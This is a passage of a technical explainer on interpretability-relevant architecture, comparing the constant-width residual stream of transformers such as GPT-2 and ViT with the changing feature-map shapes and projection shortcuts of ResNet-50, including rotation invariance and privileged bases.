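# The fixed-width residual stream of transformers and the stage-wise feature maps of convolutional networks

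## Transformers, convolutional networks and the shapes of their internal states

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which takes an array of numbers and computes another. The arrays in between are the network's internal states, which interpretability researchers study to work out what a trained network computes and how. Most of this research is on convolutional networks and transformers. Convolutional networks were for years the standard design for image recognition. Transformers were introduced in 2017 for machine translation, and nearly all large language models and many image models now use them.

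Convolutional networks and transformers store their internal states in arrays of different shapes. A typical convolutional network begins with a large grid of positions and few values at each, and ends with a small grid and many values at each. A typical transformer keeps the same number of positions, and the same number of values at each, from the first layer to the last. This constant shape makes it easy to take a state from the middle of the network and treat it as though it came from the end, as several popular methods for interpreting language models do. The examples here are ResNet-50, a convolutional image classifier; ViT-B/16, a transformer that classifies images; and GPT-2 small, a transformer that predicts text.

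### An image in ResNet-50

A colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers, for red, green and blue. The grid of numbers for each colour is called a channel. A convolutional layer slides a small filter over the image. At each place, a 3×3 filter multiplies the values at the nine positions under it, in every channel, by learned weights and adds the products to give one number. The weights are the same everywhere, so a filter that responds to a vertical edge does so anywhere in the image. A layer has many filters, and each produces one channel of the output. The output, called a feature map, is a grid with one value per channel at each position, and its width is the number of channels.

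The stride is the distance the filter moves between calculations. With a stride of 1 and some padding at the edges, the output grid is as large as the input grid. With a stride of 2, it has half the height and half the width. The receptive field of a value is the region of the original image that can affect it. One 3×3 convolution gives a receptive field of 3×3 pixels, a second gives 5×5, and so on.

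Batch normalisation and the ReLU (rectified linear unit) usually accompany a convolution. Batch normalisation rescales each channel using that channel's mean and variance over a batch of training images. After training, these statistics are constants, so the operation is a fixed scaling and shift. The ReLU replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. This nonlinearity makes depth useful, because a stack of purely linear layers is equivalent to a single linear layer.

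ResNet-50 comes from He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, who wanted to know why very deep networks trained badly. A plain 34-layer network of theirs misclassified 28.54% of validation images in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, while a plain 18-layer network misclassified 27.94%. Overfitting could not explain the gap, because the deeper network also did worse on its own training images. This was odd: extra layers that simply copied their input would have done no harm, yet training did not find even that solution. Their remedy was the residual block, which computes

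y = F(x) + x

where x is the block's input and F is a short stack of convolutions. The "+ x" is an identity shortcut, a connection that carries the input unchanged to the point of addition. A block that has nothing useful to contribute can now copy its input by driving the weights of F towards zero. With shortcuts in place the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03%, against 27.88% for the 18-layer one.

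In ResNet-50 each F has three convolutions: a 1×1 convolution that reduces the number of channels, a 3×3 convolution on the reduced map, and another 1×1 convolution that restores the number of channels. A 1×1 convolution is a linear map that acts on each position separately. Batch normalisation follows every convolution. A ReLU follows each of the first two normalisations, and the last ReLU comes after the addition.

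The network's first layer applies 64 filters of 7×7 with stride 2 to an image of 224×224 pixels, which gives a map of 112×112×64. A pooling layer then keeps the largest value in each 3×3 window, again with stride 2, and shrinks the grid to 56×56. Sixteen residual blocks follow in four stages. Within a stage, all blocks produce maps with the same resolution and number of channels. The first stage has three blocks with maps of 56×56×256, the second has four with maps of 28×28×512, the third has six with maps of 14×14×1024, and the fourth has three with maps of 7×7×2048.

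The output head, the final part of the network, turns the last state into an answer. ResNet-50's head averages each channel over the 49 remaining positions, which leaves 2,048 numbers. A linear layer turns these into 1,000 scores called logits, one per class, and a softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

### The same image in ViT-B/16

A transformer works on a sequence of vectors. In a language model, each vector represents a token, which is a word or part of one. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer et al., 2020) adapted the transformer to images with as few changes as possible. Its Vision Transformer (ViT) cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. In the name ViT-B/16, B stands for "Base", the smallest of the paper's three model sizes, and 16 is the side length of each patch in pixels.

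A 224×224 image yields a 14×14 grid, or 196 patches, each with 16×16×3 = 768 numbers. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector of 768 components. The two figures match by coincidence, since larger models use the same kind of map to produce vectors of 1,024 or 1,280 components. The network adds a learned vector to each patch's vector to mark its position, and puts one extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. The state is then 197 vectors of 768 components, and it has this shape after each of the twelve layers.

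Each layer has two parts. The first is attention, the only operation in the network that moves information between positions. From the vector at each position, attention computes three shorter vectors by learned linear maps: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key measures how strongly the second should contribute to the first. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the calculation is

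Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

where d_k is the length of a query. The result at each position is a weighted average of the values at all positions. ViT-B/16 runs twelve such calculations side by side in each layer, the attention heads (no relation to the output head), each with vectors of length 64, and a further linear map brings their joined results back to 768 components.

The second part is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which acts on each position separately. It expands the vector from 768 components to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function much like a smoothed ReLU, and maps the result back to 768. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), who introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*, note that this is equivalent to two convolutions of size 1. A transformer and a ResNet therefore do rather similar work at each position. The ResNet-50 block narrows its channels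 in the middle, whereas the transformer MLP widens them, but both return to their starting width.

Both parts of the layer sit in a residual block. If z is the state before the layer, the layer computes

z′ = Attention(LN(z)) + z, then z″ = MLP(LN(z′)) + z′

with Attention here standing for all twelve heads together. LN is layer normalisation. For a single position, it subtracts the mean of the vector's components, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift to each component. Unlike batch normalisation, it computes its mean and standard deviation afresh for every vector, after training as well as during it. In ViT it acts only on the copy that enters attention or the MLP, and the state itself passes on to the addition untouched.

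After twelve of these layers, the final state is the sum of the initial vectors and 24 contributions, twelve from attention and twelve from MLPs. This running sum is the residual stream, a term that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) prefer in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* because it emphasises the addition. ViT's output head normalises the class token once more and maps its 768 components to class scores. The head doesn't directly use the other 196 vectors, so their information can affect the scores only through attention in earlier layers.

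### GPT-2 small and the three networks compared

Radford, Wu and colleagues describe GPT-2, a family of OpenAI language models, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. The smallest model has twelve layers and a width of 768, like ViT-B/16. (The paper gives its size as 117 million parameters, which OpenAI later corrected to 124 million.) It accepts up to 1,024 tokens at a time from a vocabulary of 50,257. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions.

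After the last layer, the output head of a language model applies a final layer normalisation and then a matrix called the unembedding, which maps the vector at each position to one logit for every token in the vocabulary. The head works on each position separately because the model predicts a next token at each one, whereas an image classifier gives a single answer for the whole image. The table shows each network's internal state partway through a forward pass.

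| Network and place | Positions | Width | Values in the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, first stage (3 blocks) | 56×56 = 3,136 | 256 | 802,816 |
| ResNet-50, second stage (4 blocks) | 28×28 = 784 | 512 | 401,408 |
| ResNet-50, third stage (6 blocks) | 14×14 = 196 | 1,024 | 200,704 |
| ResNet-50, fourth stage (3 blocks) | 7×7 = 49 | 2,048 | 100,352 |
| ViT-B/16, after any of 12 layers | 196 + 1 = 197 | 768 | 151,296 |
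| GPT-2 small, after any of 12 layers, full context | 1,024 | 768 | 786,432 |

The number of positions in a transformer depends on the input. A shorter text gives GPT-2 fewer vectors, and a larger image gives ViT more patches. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues fine-tuned a larger model on images of 512×512 pixels, still with 16-pixel patches, the sequence grew to 1,024 patches plus the class token. The width of each vector did not change, and every layer still had the same number of positions.

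### Why the shapes differ

For the stages of a ResNet the main reason is cost. A k×k convolution on a map of height H and width W, with C channels in and C′ channels out, needs

H × W × k² × C × C′

multiplications. Halve H and W and the cost falls to a quarter; double C and C′ and it returns to where it was. He and colleagues adopt this as a design rule and give the level cost as their reason for it. In ResNet-50 the 3×3 convolution of an ordinary block acts on 64 channels in the first stage, then on 128, 256 and 512, and in every stage it takes the same 115.6 million multiplications. (The block at each stage boundary is an exception, since its input still has the old size.) The state shrinks all the while, by half at each boundary, because the number of positions falls by four and the number of channels only doubles. Without the smaller grid the late layers would be out of reach: a single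 3×3 convolution with 512 channels on a 56×56 map would need about 7.4 billion multiplications, nearly twice the 3.8 billion of the whole network.

The receptive field also grows faster on smaller grids. Neighbouring positions on the 56×56 map are 4 pixels apart in the image, so a 3×3 convolution there adds 8 pixels to the side of the receptive field. On the 7×7 map they are 32 pixels apart, and the same convolution adds 64. ResNet-50 reaches a receptive field of about 480 pixels on a side, more than twice the side of the image. If its maps had stayed at 56×56, its sixteen 3×3 convolutions would have brought the receptive field to only about 140 pixels, and no value in the last map could have depended on the whole image.

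Transformers can connect distant positions without shrinking the grid. Vaswani and colleagues stress that attention connects any two positions in a single layer, whereas a stack of ordinary convolutions needs more layers the farther apart the positions are. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues checked how far this holds in trained networks by measuring how strongly each pixel influences the centre of the state at various depths. In ResNet-50 the influential region was small and grew gradually. In a ViT it was larger from the early layers on and became much more global about midway through the network.

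The computation attention requires grows with the number of query-key pairs, which is the square of the number of positions. Treating each of the 50,176 pixels in a 224×224 image as a position would give about 2.5 billion pairs per attention head, while ViT's 197 vectors give 38,809. ViT achieves this reduction by cutting the image into patches before the first transformer layer. The patches form a 14×14 grid, the same size that ResNet-50 reaches in its third stage, and ViT keeps this size through all its layers.

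The residual stream has a constant width because residual connections add vectors together, and only vectors of the same length can be added. Vaswani and colleagues gave the embeddings and every sublayer of the original transformer an output of 512 components, a number they call d_model. They say they did this to make the residual connections possible. Layers whose inputs and outputs have the same width can be stacked to any depth, which is why Jurafsky and Martin (2025) call the design modular in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*. The constant width also allows the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and, transposed, to turn vectors into token scores, as it did in the original transformer.

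Residual addition also requires matching sizes in a ResNet. Within a stage, ResNet-50 keeps the size constant, as a transformer does. Where the sizes differ, it applies a learned map to the shortcut. A transformer could do the same. Its constant width is a simple and convenient choice that attention does not require.

### Size and the other differences

A researcher can see what GPT-2 small would predict if it stopped after its sixth layer by applying the output head to the state at that point. This works without adjustment because the state at each position has 768 components, the same number the head takes as input. In ResNet-50, the multiplication is undefined for the first stage, because each position has 256 components and the output head takes 2,048. Only the fourth stage produces states of the required size.

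Matching sizes do not guarantee a meaningful result, though. The head's weights suit the last layer's states, and an earlier layer may use the same 768 components differently. Jurafsky and Martin write that in language models, the residual stream at a position mostly represents the current token early in the network and usually represents the next token near the end. ResNet-50 also differs from GPT-2 in ways unrelated to size. Elhage and colleagues note that a transformer's residual stream is linear, while ResNets apply nonlinear functions to theirs. A ResNet also uses convolutions instead of attention, and its head averages over positions, which a language model's head does not do.

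Any of these could explain why a method that works on GPT-2 does badly on ResNet-50, and comparing only these two networks cannot show which one is responsible. The question is therefore which methods of interpreting a network depend on its state staying the same size from layer to layer, and which depend on another property of transformers.

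## What makes a residual stream one shared space

Elhage and colleagues think of the residual stream, the sum of the embedding and all layer outputs so far, as a communication channel that all the layers share and that does no processing of its own. For layer 9 to use what layer 3 wrote, it has to read the stream in the same coordinates, and keeping the state the same size at every layer doesn't guarantee that.

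### The running sum

The algebra comes from He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, a sequel to the original ResNet paper whose aim was to train networks of up to a thousand layers. They write a residual block in two steps:

y_l = h(x_l) + F_l(x_l), then x_{l+1} = f(y_l)

Here x_l is the state that enters block l, h is whatever the shortcut does to that state, F_l stands for the block's own layers, and f is whatever happens after the addition. In most blocks of ResNet-50, h is the identity (it returns its input unchanged) and f is a ReLU. If h and f are both the identity, the block computes x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(x_l). The next block gives x_{l+2} = x_l + F_l(x_l) + F_{l+1}(x_{l+1}), and so on up to any later state:

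x_L = x_l + Σ F_i(x_i), with i running from l to L − 1

Setting l to 0 gives the residual stream. In a network without shortcuts, ignoring normalisation and ReLUs, the last state is the product of all the weight matrices applied to x_0, so it has no term that belongs to just one layer.

The formula does not make the network linear. Each F_i is a nonlinear function, and its input x_i already contains the earlier contributions, so a change to an early term changes the later ones too. This is one reason calling the stream "linear" is contentious.

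Both identities are necessary. Suppose the shortcut multiplies the state by a constant λ in every block. The original state then reaches block L multiplied by λ once for each block on the way, and with λ = 0.5 about a thousandth of it remains after ten blocks. Suppose instead that f is a ReLU. For each channel,

ReLU(x + F) = x + max(F, −x)

so the amount that a block really adds depends on what the state already holds. A channel that stands at 2 can fall by 2 at most, however negative the block's output is.

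He and colleagues note in a footnote that their derivation does not strictly hold for blocks that change the size of the feature map, because h is not the identity there. Their ImageNet networks have only three such blocks, and they suggest reading the formula as covering the blocks that share one feature-map size. The three exceptions hardly mattered for their goal of easier training, but they matter more for comparing the first stage of a ResNet with its last, because the running sum starts again at each one.

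### Four conditions

A shared stream has to meet four conditions, which are easy to confuse. The states must all be the same size. An identity shortcut must carry each state forward. No nonlinear operation may act on the state along that shortcut. The layers and the output head must read the state through a linear map, apart from normalisation.

A layer's input can be traced back to its sources only if the layer reads the stream linearly. If one block adds 3 to a channel and another adds −5, a layer that multiplies the channel by a weight w receives 3w − 5w, so each block's contribution is clear. A layer that first applies a ReLU receives 0. The first block alone would have given it 3 and the second alone 0, so the separate contributions don't add up to the input.

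| Network | Same size | Identity shortcut | Nothing nonlinear on the carried state | Linear reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer such as GPT-2 or ViT | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, up to normalisation |
| Plain convolutional network, same channel count throughout | Yes | No | Nothing carried | Nothing carried |
| Pre-activation ResNet, inside a stage | Yes | Yes | Yes | No: a ReLU comes before each branch's convolutions |
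| Post-activation ResNet such as ResNet-50, inside a stage | Yes | Yes | No: a ReLU acts on every sum | Yes |
| Any ResNet, across a stage boundary | No | No | As inside a stage | As inside a stage |
| Inception | Not in general | No | Nothing carried | Nothing carried |

Transformers such as GPT-2 and ViT meet the condition that nothing nonlinear acts on the carried state, because they normalise only the copy that each layer reads. The original 2017 transformer normalised that state itself after every addition, so strictly speaking it does not meet the condition.

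Neither ResNet design keeps both the residual stream and every read from it linear. In ResNet-50, a post-activation network, the ReLU after the addition changes the state that all later blocks receive, though the next block's first convolution reads that state linearly. Kaiming He and colleagues proposed the pre-activation design in 2016 to keep the shortcut path free of other operations. They moved batch normalisation and the ReLU inside the branch, ahead of the convolutions, and added an extra normalisation and ReLU before the output head. The sum now passes from block to block unchanged, but every block and the head read it through a ReLU. Elhage and colleagues cover both designs when they contrast ResNets with transformers, noting that in ResNets nonlinear functions act either on the residual stream or at every access to it.

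The ReLU on the sum disturbs the stream more in deeper networks. Kaiming He and colleagues monitored a 164-layer post-activation network during training and found that the sums soon settled mostly above zero, where a ReLU changes nothing. With 1,000 layers, the ReLU cut values off more often. Consistent with this, pre-activation helped the deeper network more on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It lowered the test error from 5.93% to 5.46% with 164 layers and from 7.61% to 4.92% with 1,001 layers. Some of the gain may come from batch normalisation, which pre-activation applies to the input of every weight layer. For a network as shallow as ResNet-50, the additive formula may therefore be a fair approximation inside a stage.

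The original form of Inception, a family of convolutional image classifiers from Google, has no such sum, even approximately. Each module applies filters of several sizes to the same input and concatenates the results, stacking their channels into one thicker feature map. The next module receives only this new map. Even if two neighbouring modules produce the same number of channels, channel 40 of one and channel 40 of the other come from separate filters, and no shortcut relates them.

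### Rotating a transformer

A thought experiment makes the idea of a shared space more exact. Take an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths, and apply it to the state at every position of a transformer, so that x becomes Rx. Left as they are, the layers would misread the result. But every layer reads the stream through one matrix and writes to it through another, and these matrices can absorb the rotation. An MLP computes F(x) = W_out σ(W_in x), where σ is its nonlinear function. Replace W_in with W_in Rᵀ and W_out with R W_out. Because RᵀR is the identity, the new MLP gives

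R W_out σ(W_in Rᵀ R x) = R F(x)

and the addition gives Rx + R F(x) = R(x + F(x)), which is the old result, rotated. The same change works for attention, whose queries, keys and values come from matrices that read the stream. Rotate the embeddings as well, let the unembedding absorb Rᵀ, and the network produces the same logits as before from entirely different internal numbers.

Elhage and colleagues conclude that the residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that the architecture does not favour any particular set of coordinates. The 300th component of GPT-2's state is therefore an arbitrary axis, and a network with any other direction in its place could behave identically, so they advise against studying the stream one component at a time.

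The layer normalisation in GPT-2 and ViT is a complication because two of its steps depend on the choice of coordinates. It subtracts the mean, which removes the part of the vector along the direction (1, 1, …, 1), and it multiplies each component by its own learned gain. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) folds the mean subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream and the gains into the matrices that read from it. This leaves RMSNorm, which only divides a vector by its length (up to a constant). Rotation does not change a vector's length, so rotating before RMSNorm gives the same result as rotating after it. The paper uses this to prove that the rotated network is equivalent to the original.

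A numerical check in *KroQuant* (2026) shows that the folding is essential. It compares each type of normalisation with a version that rotates the input first and rotates the output back. The largest discrepancy was 0.0000017 for RMSNorm, which is rounding error, and 0.92 for layer normalisation. Even with RMSNorm, this works only for rotations and reflections, because a map that stretches some directions more than others changes the lengths of vectors.

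Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, applied the rotation to a trained 200-million-parameter language model whose version of RMSNorm has a single gain for all components. Random rotations raised its test loss of about 3.02 by much less than the differences between models trained from different random seeds. The argument also applies to vision transformers, where *GLF-Q* (2026) uses the same rotation from the patch embedding and class token through to the classifier, after folding the layer normalisation.

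### What a ReLU allows

The same trick fails on a network that applies a ReLU to each channel of its state. For example, rotating a two-channel state by 90 degrees turns (a, b) into (−b, a). A ReLU leaves (1, 1) and (1, 2) unchanged. If they are rotated first, they become (−1, 1) and (−2, 1), and the ReLU turns both into (0, 1). No change to the later weights can recover the difference between them.

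An invertible linear map applied before a ReLU can be replaced by a linear map applied after it only if the original map reorders the channels and multiplies each by a positive number. *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (2023) gives a short proof. Suppose that A is invertible and ReLU(Ax) = B ReLU(x) for every x. If x is −1 in one channel and 0 elsewhere, the right side is zero, so every entry in that channel's column of A must be zero or positive. Inputs with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere then show that B equals A. Now suppose that some row of A has two positive entries, p and q. For an input with −q in p's channel, p in q's channel and zeros elsewhere, this row of Ax equals −pq + pq = 0. On the right side, the ReLU first removes the −q, so the row gives pq, which is not zero. Each row therefore has at most one positive entry, and since A is invertible, it can only reorder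 and rescale the channels.

A ReLU on a network's state thus makes the channels a privileged basis. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, tested whether the distinction holds in trained networks. They took a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, transformed the channels just before one of its ReLUs, froze everything up to that point and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs. The network lost much less accuracy when they reordered and rescaled the channels than when they rotated them.

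In a second experiment, Godfrey and colleagues measured interpretability with network dissection, which counts how many channels respond to a single recognisable concept. They repeated the count after rotating the state. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the count fell as the rotation moved away from the original channels. It did not fall in a ResNet-50 they trained without the ReLU after the addition, and it rose in ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that also has no activation function at this point.

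All three networks are convolutional and change width between stages, so neither property can explain the contrast. Without the ReLU on the sum, the blocks inside a stage of the modified ResNet-50 meet all four conditions in the table. But losing the privileged basis makes it less informative to read channels one by one, as both networks without the ReLU had far fewer concept-matching channels to begin with.

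The rotation argument concerns what an architecture permits, but training can still favour some coordinates over others. Elhage and colleagues found that, in their 200-million-parameter model, 20 to 60 of the stream's 1,280 components typically reached magnitudes above 6 at some point in a test batch. If the model stored its features in random directions, large values would be spread over many components. The distribution of values looked the way random directions predict only after the researchers rotated the stream.

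Layer normalisation did not cause the outliers, since a model with rotation-independent normalisation had outliers at least as strong. Transformers also don't need special coordinates to work. With a different random rotation at every point where a layer read from or wrote to the stream, a model trained just as well as the original, and the outliers in its stream disappeared. The remaining candidate was Adam, the usual training algorithm for transformers, which scales the update of each weight separately, so its updates depend on the coordinates in which the weights are stored. Elhage and colleagues did not consider this explanation proved, but a later LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports it. A 12-million-parameter model trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, which has no such scaling, showed no privileged basis. So a single component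 of GPT-2's stream may be unusual after all, but the likely reason would be its training, not its architecture.

### One basis for every layer

Rotating a transformer's residual stream works only if every layer uses the same rotation R. If layer 3 wrote in one set of coordinates and layer 9 read in another, the shortcut would carry layer 3's contribution to layer 9 in a form that layer 9 could not use.

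A plain network has no such constraint, even if all its layers have the same width. In a plain network with 512 channels throughout, swapping channels 3 and 7 in the output of the fourth layer, along with the matching input weights of the fifth, leaves the network's final output unchanged. No other layer needs to change. Godfrey and colleagues prove that each layer of a plain ReLU network can have its own reordering and rescaling, whereas layers joined by residual connections must all share one. Channel 3 of one layer in a plain network therefore has no built-in relation to channel 3 of the next. If someone removed the fifth layer, the sixth would receive an array of the right size, but with its channels in an order that the sixth layer's weights were not trained for.

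A shared space requires the layers' outputs to have equal width, because they are added together. It also requires the identity shortcut, since only that forces each coordinate to have the same meaning in every layer.

Godfrey and colleagues trained a plain five-layer network with 512 channels in every layer. They were comparing the states of networks trained from different random seeds, and wanted to know whether growing channel counts explained why the similarity fell with depth. The similarity fell in much the same way at constant width. This is only indirect evidence, because it compares different networks rather than the layers of one network, but it gives no sign that constant width by itself changes how a plain network organises its states.

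The stream's width doesn't matter as long as all the layers use the same one. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) points out that R, the matrix applied to the stream, can be rectangular if it preserves lengths. This produces a transformer with a wider stream and the same behaviour, in which every layer reads and writes the old stream inside the new one.

Layers that share a basis can still use different parts of the space. Ashkboos and colleagues found this when they tried to shrink language models. They planned to find one rotation that would gather most of the variation in the stream into a few components, and then to delete the rest from every layer. But the directions with the most variation differed from block to block, so they gave each block its own rotation. A block's contribution must be in the same coordinates as the state it joins, so each shortcut now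 needed a matrix to convert the old coordinates into the new ones. They could not fold this matrix into the existing weights, so the network has to apply it at every block. A projection shortcut in a ResNet puts a learned matrix in the same place.

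## What a stage boundary does to the shortcut path

At the start of each stage after the first, a learned matrix on ResNet-50's shortcut converts the state to a smaller grid with more channels so that the network can add to it.

### From the first stage to the second

The last block of the first stage produces a map x of 56×56 positions with 256 channels. The second stage works with 28×28 positions and 512 channels. He and colleagues wrote the block that connects them in 2015 as

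y = F(x) + W_s x

In the original design, the branch F starts with a 1×1 convolution with 128 filters and a stride of 2, which gives a 28×28×128 map. A 3×3 convolution keeps that size, and another 1×1 convolution raises the number of channels to 512. On the shortcut, W_s is a 512×256 matrix. The network applies it as a 1×1 convolution with a stride of 2, to the vector at every second position in every second row. Both paths now give 28×28×512 maps. The network batch-normalises each map, adds the two, and applies a ReLU.

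Every new channel on the shortcut is a weighted sum of all 256 old ones, so new channel 40 has no special connection with old channel 40. The matrix changes the coordinates of the vectors it is applied to, but it doesn't have to lose any information about them, since 512 numbers are more than enough to hold 256.

Duta, Liu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Improved Residual Networks for Image and Video Recognition* that ResNet-50 has four of these projection shortcuts. Three halve the resolution and double the number of channels. The other is in the first block, where the number of channels rises from 64 to 256 and the grid stays at 56×56.

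### Padding instead of projecting

The sizes can also be matched without a learned matrix. He and colleagues compared three options on a 34-layer ResNet. Option A keeps the old channels and fills the new ones with zeros. Option B uses projections at the boundaries and identity shortcuts elsewhere. Option C uses projections everywhere. Where the grid shrinks, all three take every second position in each direction. The table gives errors on ImageNet's validation images. A top-5 error means the correct class was not among the network's five highest-scoring ones.

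| 34-layer network | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| No shortcuts | 28.54% | 10.02% |
| A: zero-padding at boundaries | 25.03% | 7.76% |
| B: projections at boundaries only | 24.52% | 7.46% |
| C: projections on all shortcuts | 24.19% | 7.40% |

Having shortcuts matters far more than which kind they are. "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" attributes B's small advantage over A to the padded channels, which receive nothing from the shortcut and so have no residual learning, and C's advantage over B to C's thirteen extra matrices. It drops C to save memory and computation. In ResNet-50, C would nearly double the weights in an ordinary first-stage block, adding a 65,536-weight projection from 256 channels to 256 to the block's 69,632 convolution weights. ResNet-50 therefore uses option B.

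The difference between A and B matters much more for interpretability than for error rate. With zero-padding, the 64 channels of the first stage in a 34-layer ResNet are still the first 64 of the 512 channels in the last stage, and whatever an early block wrote to channel 40 goes into channel 40 of every later sum. The symmetry argument for shared coordinates therefore also applies to zero-padded networks. Someone who swaps two channels throughout the first stage must swap the same two channels in all later stages to keep the output the same. With a projection, they can leave the later stages as they are if they make the same swap in the columns of W_s and in the input weights of the boundary block's branch.

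Zero-padding also works when the width changes much more often. *Deep Pyramidal Residual Networks* (2016) describes PyramidNet, which adds channels in every block and zero-pads each shortcut. It avoids projections because they can hamper the flow of information in very deep networks. The paper describes the result as a mixture of a residual network and a plain one, since only the old channels have a shortcut into the block's output.

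### Which positions get through

A 1×1 convolution with a stride of 2 uses only one position in four, selected by whether its row and column numbers are even or odd. Duta and colleagues object that this selection doesn't depend on the content of the map.

The losses compound across boundaries. If the rows and columns of a first-stage map are numbered from zero, the first boundary keeps the even ones, the second keeps multiples of 4, and the third keeps multiples of 8. That leaves 7 of the 56 rows (0, 8, 16 and so on up to 48) and 7 of the 56 columns, so 49 of the 3,136 positions, or 1.6%, have a path to the last stage along shortcuts alone. The same is true of 49 of the 784 positions in the second stage and 49 of the 196 in the third. Information from any other position can reach the last stage only if a 3×3 convolution in some branch first moves it to a neighbouring position, and every branch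 contains ReLUs.

*Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) notes that the branch of the original boundary block also ignores three quarters of its input because, like the shortcut, it begins with a 1×1 convolution of stride 2. Both paths use the same quarter, so the other 2,352 vectors in the last map of the first stage have no effect on the network's output. Earlier blocks in the stage can still use the vectors at those positions in their own maps, because their branches apply 3×3 convolutions before the boundary.

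Later designs repair both paths. ResNet-B, which first appeared in a software implementation, moves the stride of 2 from the branch's first 1×1 convolution to its 3×3 convolution, whose overlapping windows cover the whole map. ResNet-D also changes the shortcut by averaging each 2×2 square of positions before applying the projection with a stride of 1, so each position contributes a quarter of its value at every boundary. *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that moving the stride raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.21% to 76.66%. Replacing the opening 7×7 convolution with three 3×3 convolutions then raised it to 76.87%, and averaging on the shortcut raised it to 77.16%. That last gain of 0.3 points is small given that averaging lets the shortcut use four times as many positions, which suggests that the branches were already passing on most of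 the information the shortcut dropped.

*ResNeSt* (2020), which describes a later family of ResNets, adopts the averaging shortcut. *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026) still uses the original form, a strided 1×1 convolution followed by batch normalisation. Some staged transformers avoid the loss differently, by joining four neighbouring vectors into one long vector before a linear map.

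Duta and colleagues take the largest value in each 3×3 window instead of an average. Their ResNet-50 had an error of 22.85%, against 23.26% with average pooling and 23.88% with the original shortcut. They also changed the window size and included the first stage, so the choice of maximum over average may not explain the whole difference. Their shortcut is harder to interpret because the maximum is not linear and can pick a different position for each channel. The vector that enters the projection may therefore combine values that never occurred together at any one position in the map.

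Averaging does not always help. *Accelerating Deep Neural Networks with Spatial Bottleneck Modules* (2018) tested it in place of a strided convolution in a module meant to speed up a 110-layer residual network. In one configuration, the error on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, rose from 25.13% to 25.82%. The paper attributes the increase to the spatial detail that averaging removes.

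### Resolution or channels

A stage boundary changes resolution and channels together, and the two changes have very different consequences for a method that reads the state through the output head. ResNet-50's head begins by averaging each channel over all positions. Suppose a map has H×W positions, with H and W even, and let x̄ be the average of its vectors. Averaging each 2×2 square gives a map with HW/4 vectors, each of them a quarter of the sum of four old ones. The average of the new map is

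(4 / HW) × (¼ × the sum of all the old vectors) = x̄

which is the average of the old map. As far as the head's averaging step is concerned, the reduction in resolution has made no difference.

The projection does make a difference, but a simple one. Because W_s is linear and acts on every position separately, projecting all the vectors and then averaging gives the same result as averaging first and then projecting, namely W_s x̄. If all three boundaries averaged before projecting, and nothing nonlinear acted on the shortcut path, a first-stage state would contribute

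W₃ W₂ W₁ x̄

to the average that the head's linear layer receives. (Batch normalisation rescales the rows of these matrices and adds a constant.) The grid sizes have dropped out of the formula altogether, while each change of channels has left a matrix behind.

With the original strided shortcut, resolution matters somewhat more. If one channel holds 8, 0, 0 and 0 in every 2×2 square, its average over the map is 2, but a shortcut that uses only the top left position passes on an average of 8. Real maps are unlikely to be so uneven, since neighbouring positions respond to overlapping regions of the image. Averaging one position in four may therefore give a decent estimate of the full average. No such estimate is possible for the channels, because a first-stage average has 256 components, the head's linear layer takes 2,048, and without the projections nothing determines which input each component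 should go to.

This difficulty comes from the learned matrix, not from the added channels alone. *Training wide residual networks for deployment using a single bit* (2018) describes a network that averages positions on the shortcut and pads the new channels with zeros. The old channels keep their places across each boundary, and their averages stay nearly the same. The averages aren't exactly equal because the 3×3 windows overlap, so some positions count up to four times as much as others. In Option C of He and colleagues, by contrast, most projections are square matrices, which preserve the size of the state but can still change its coordinates.

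The equality of averages also requires that no ReLU come between the change of resolution and the final average. If a channel holds 3, −1, −1 and −1 at four positions, averaging them and then applying a ReLU gives 0. Applying the ReLU first gives 3, 0, 0 and 0, whose average is 0.75. In ResNet-50 a ReLU follows every addition, including the last one before the head. The values that enter a boundary are therefore already zero or positive, so averaging them is harmless in itself, but the projection and the branch can both produce negative values again.

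Pre-activation networks have the same problem, both at the extra ReLU before their output head and at their stage boundaries. He and colleagues mention in the appendix of their 2016 paper that the projection shortcuts are pre-activated too, so normalisation and a ReLU act on the state before the matrix does. For a network built this way, the product W₃ W₂ W₁ x̄ is only an approximation. Duta and colleagues give an account of the design that does not fit the appendix. They argue that if all the branches produced zeros, only four successive 1×1 convolutions would remain, with no nonlinearity between them, which would make the whole shortcut path linear.

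The argument from averages also applies only to what travels along the shortcut to a head that averages over positions. The branches of later blocks have 3×3 filters that respond to the arrangement of values, which a coarser grid changes. A network that has to mark where each object is has less freedom to discard positions.

### Projections and training

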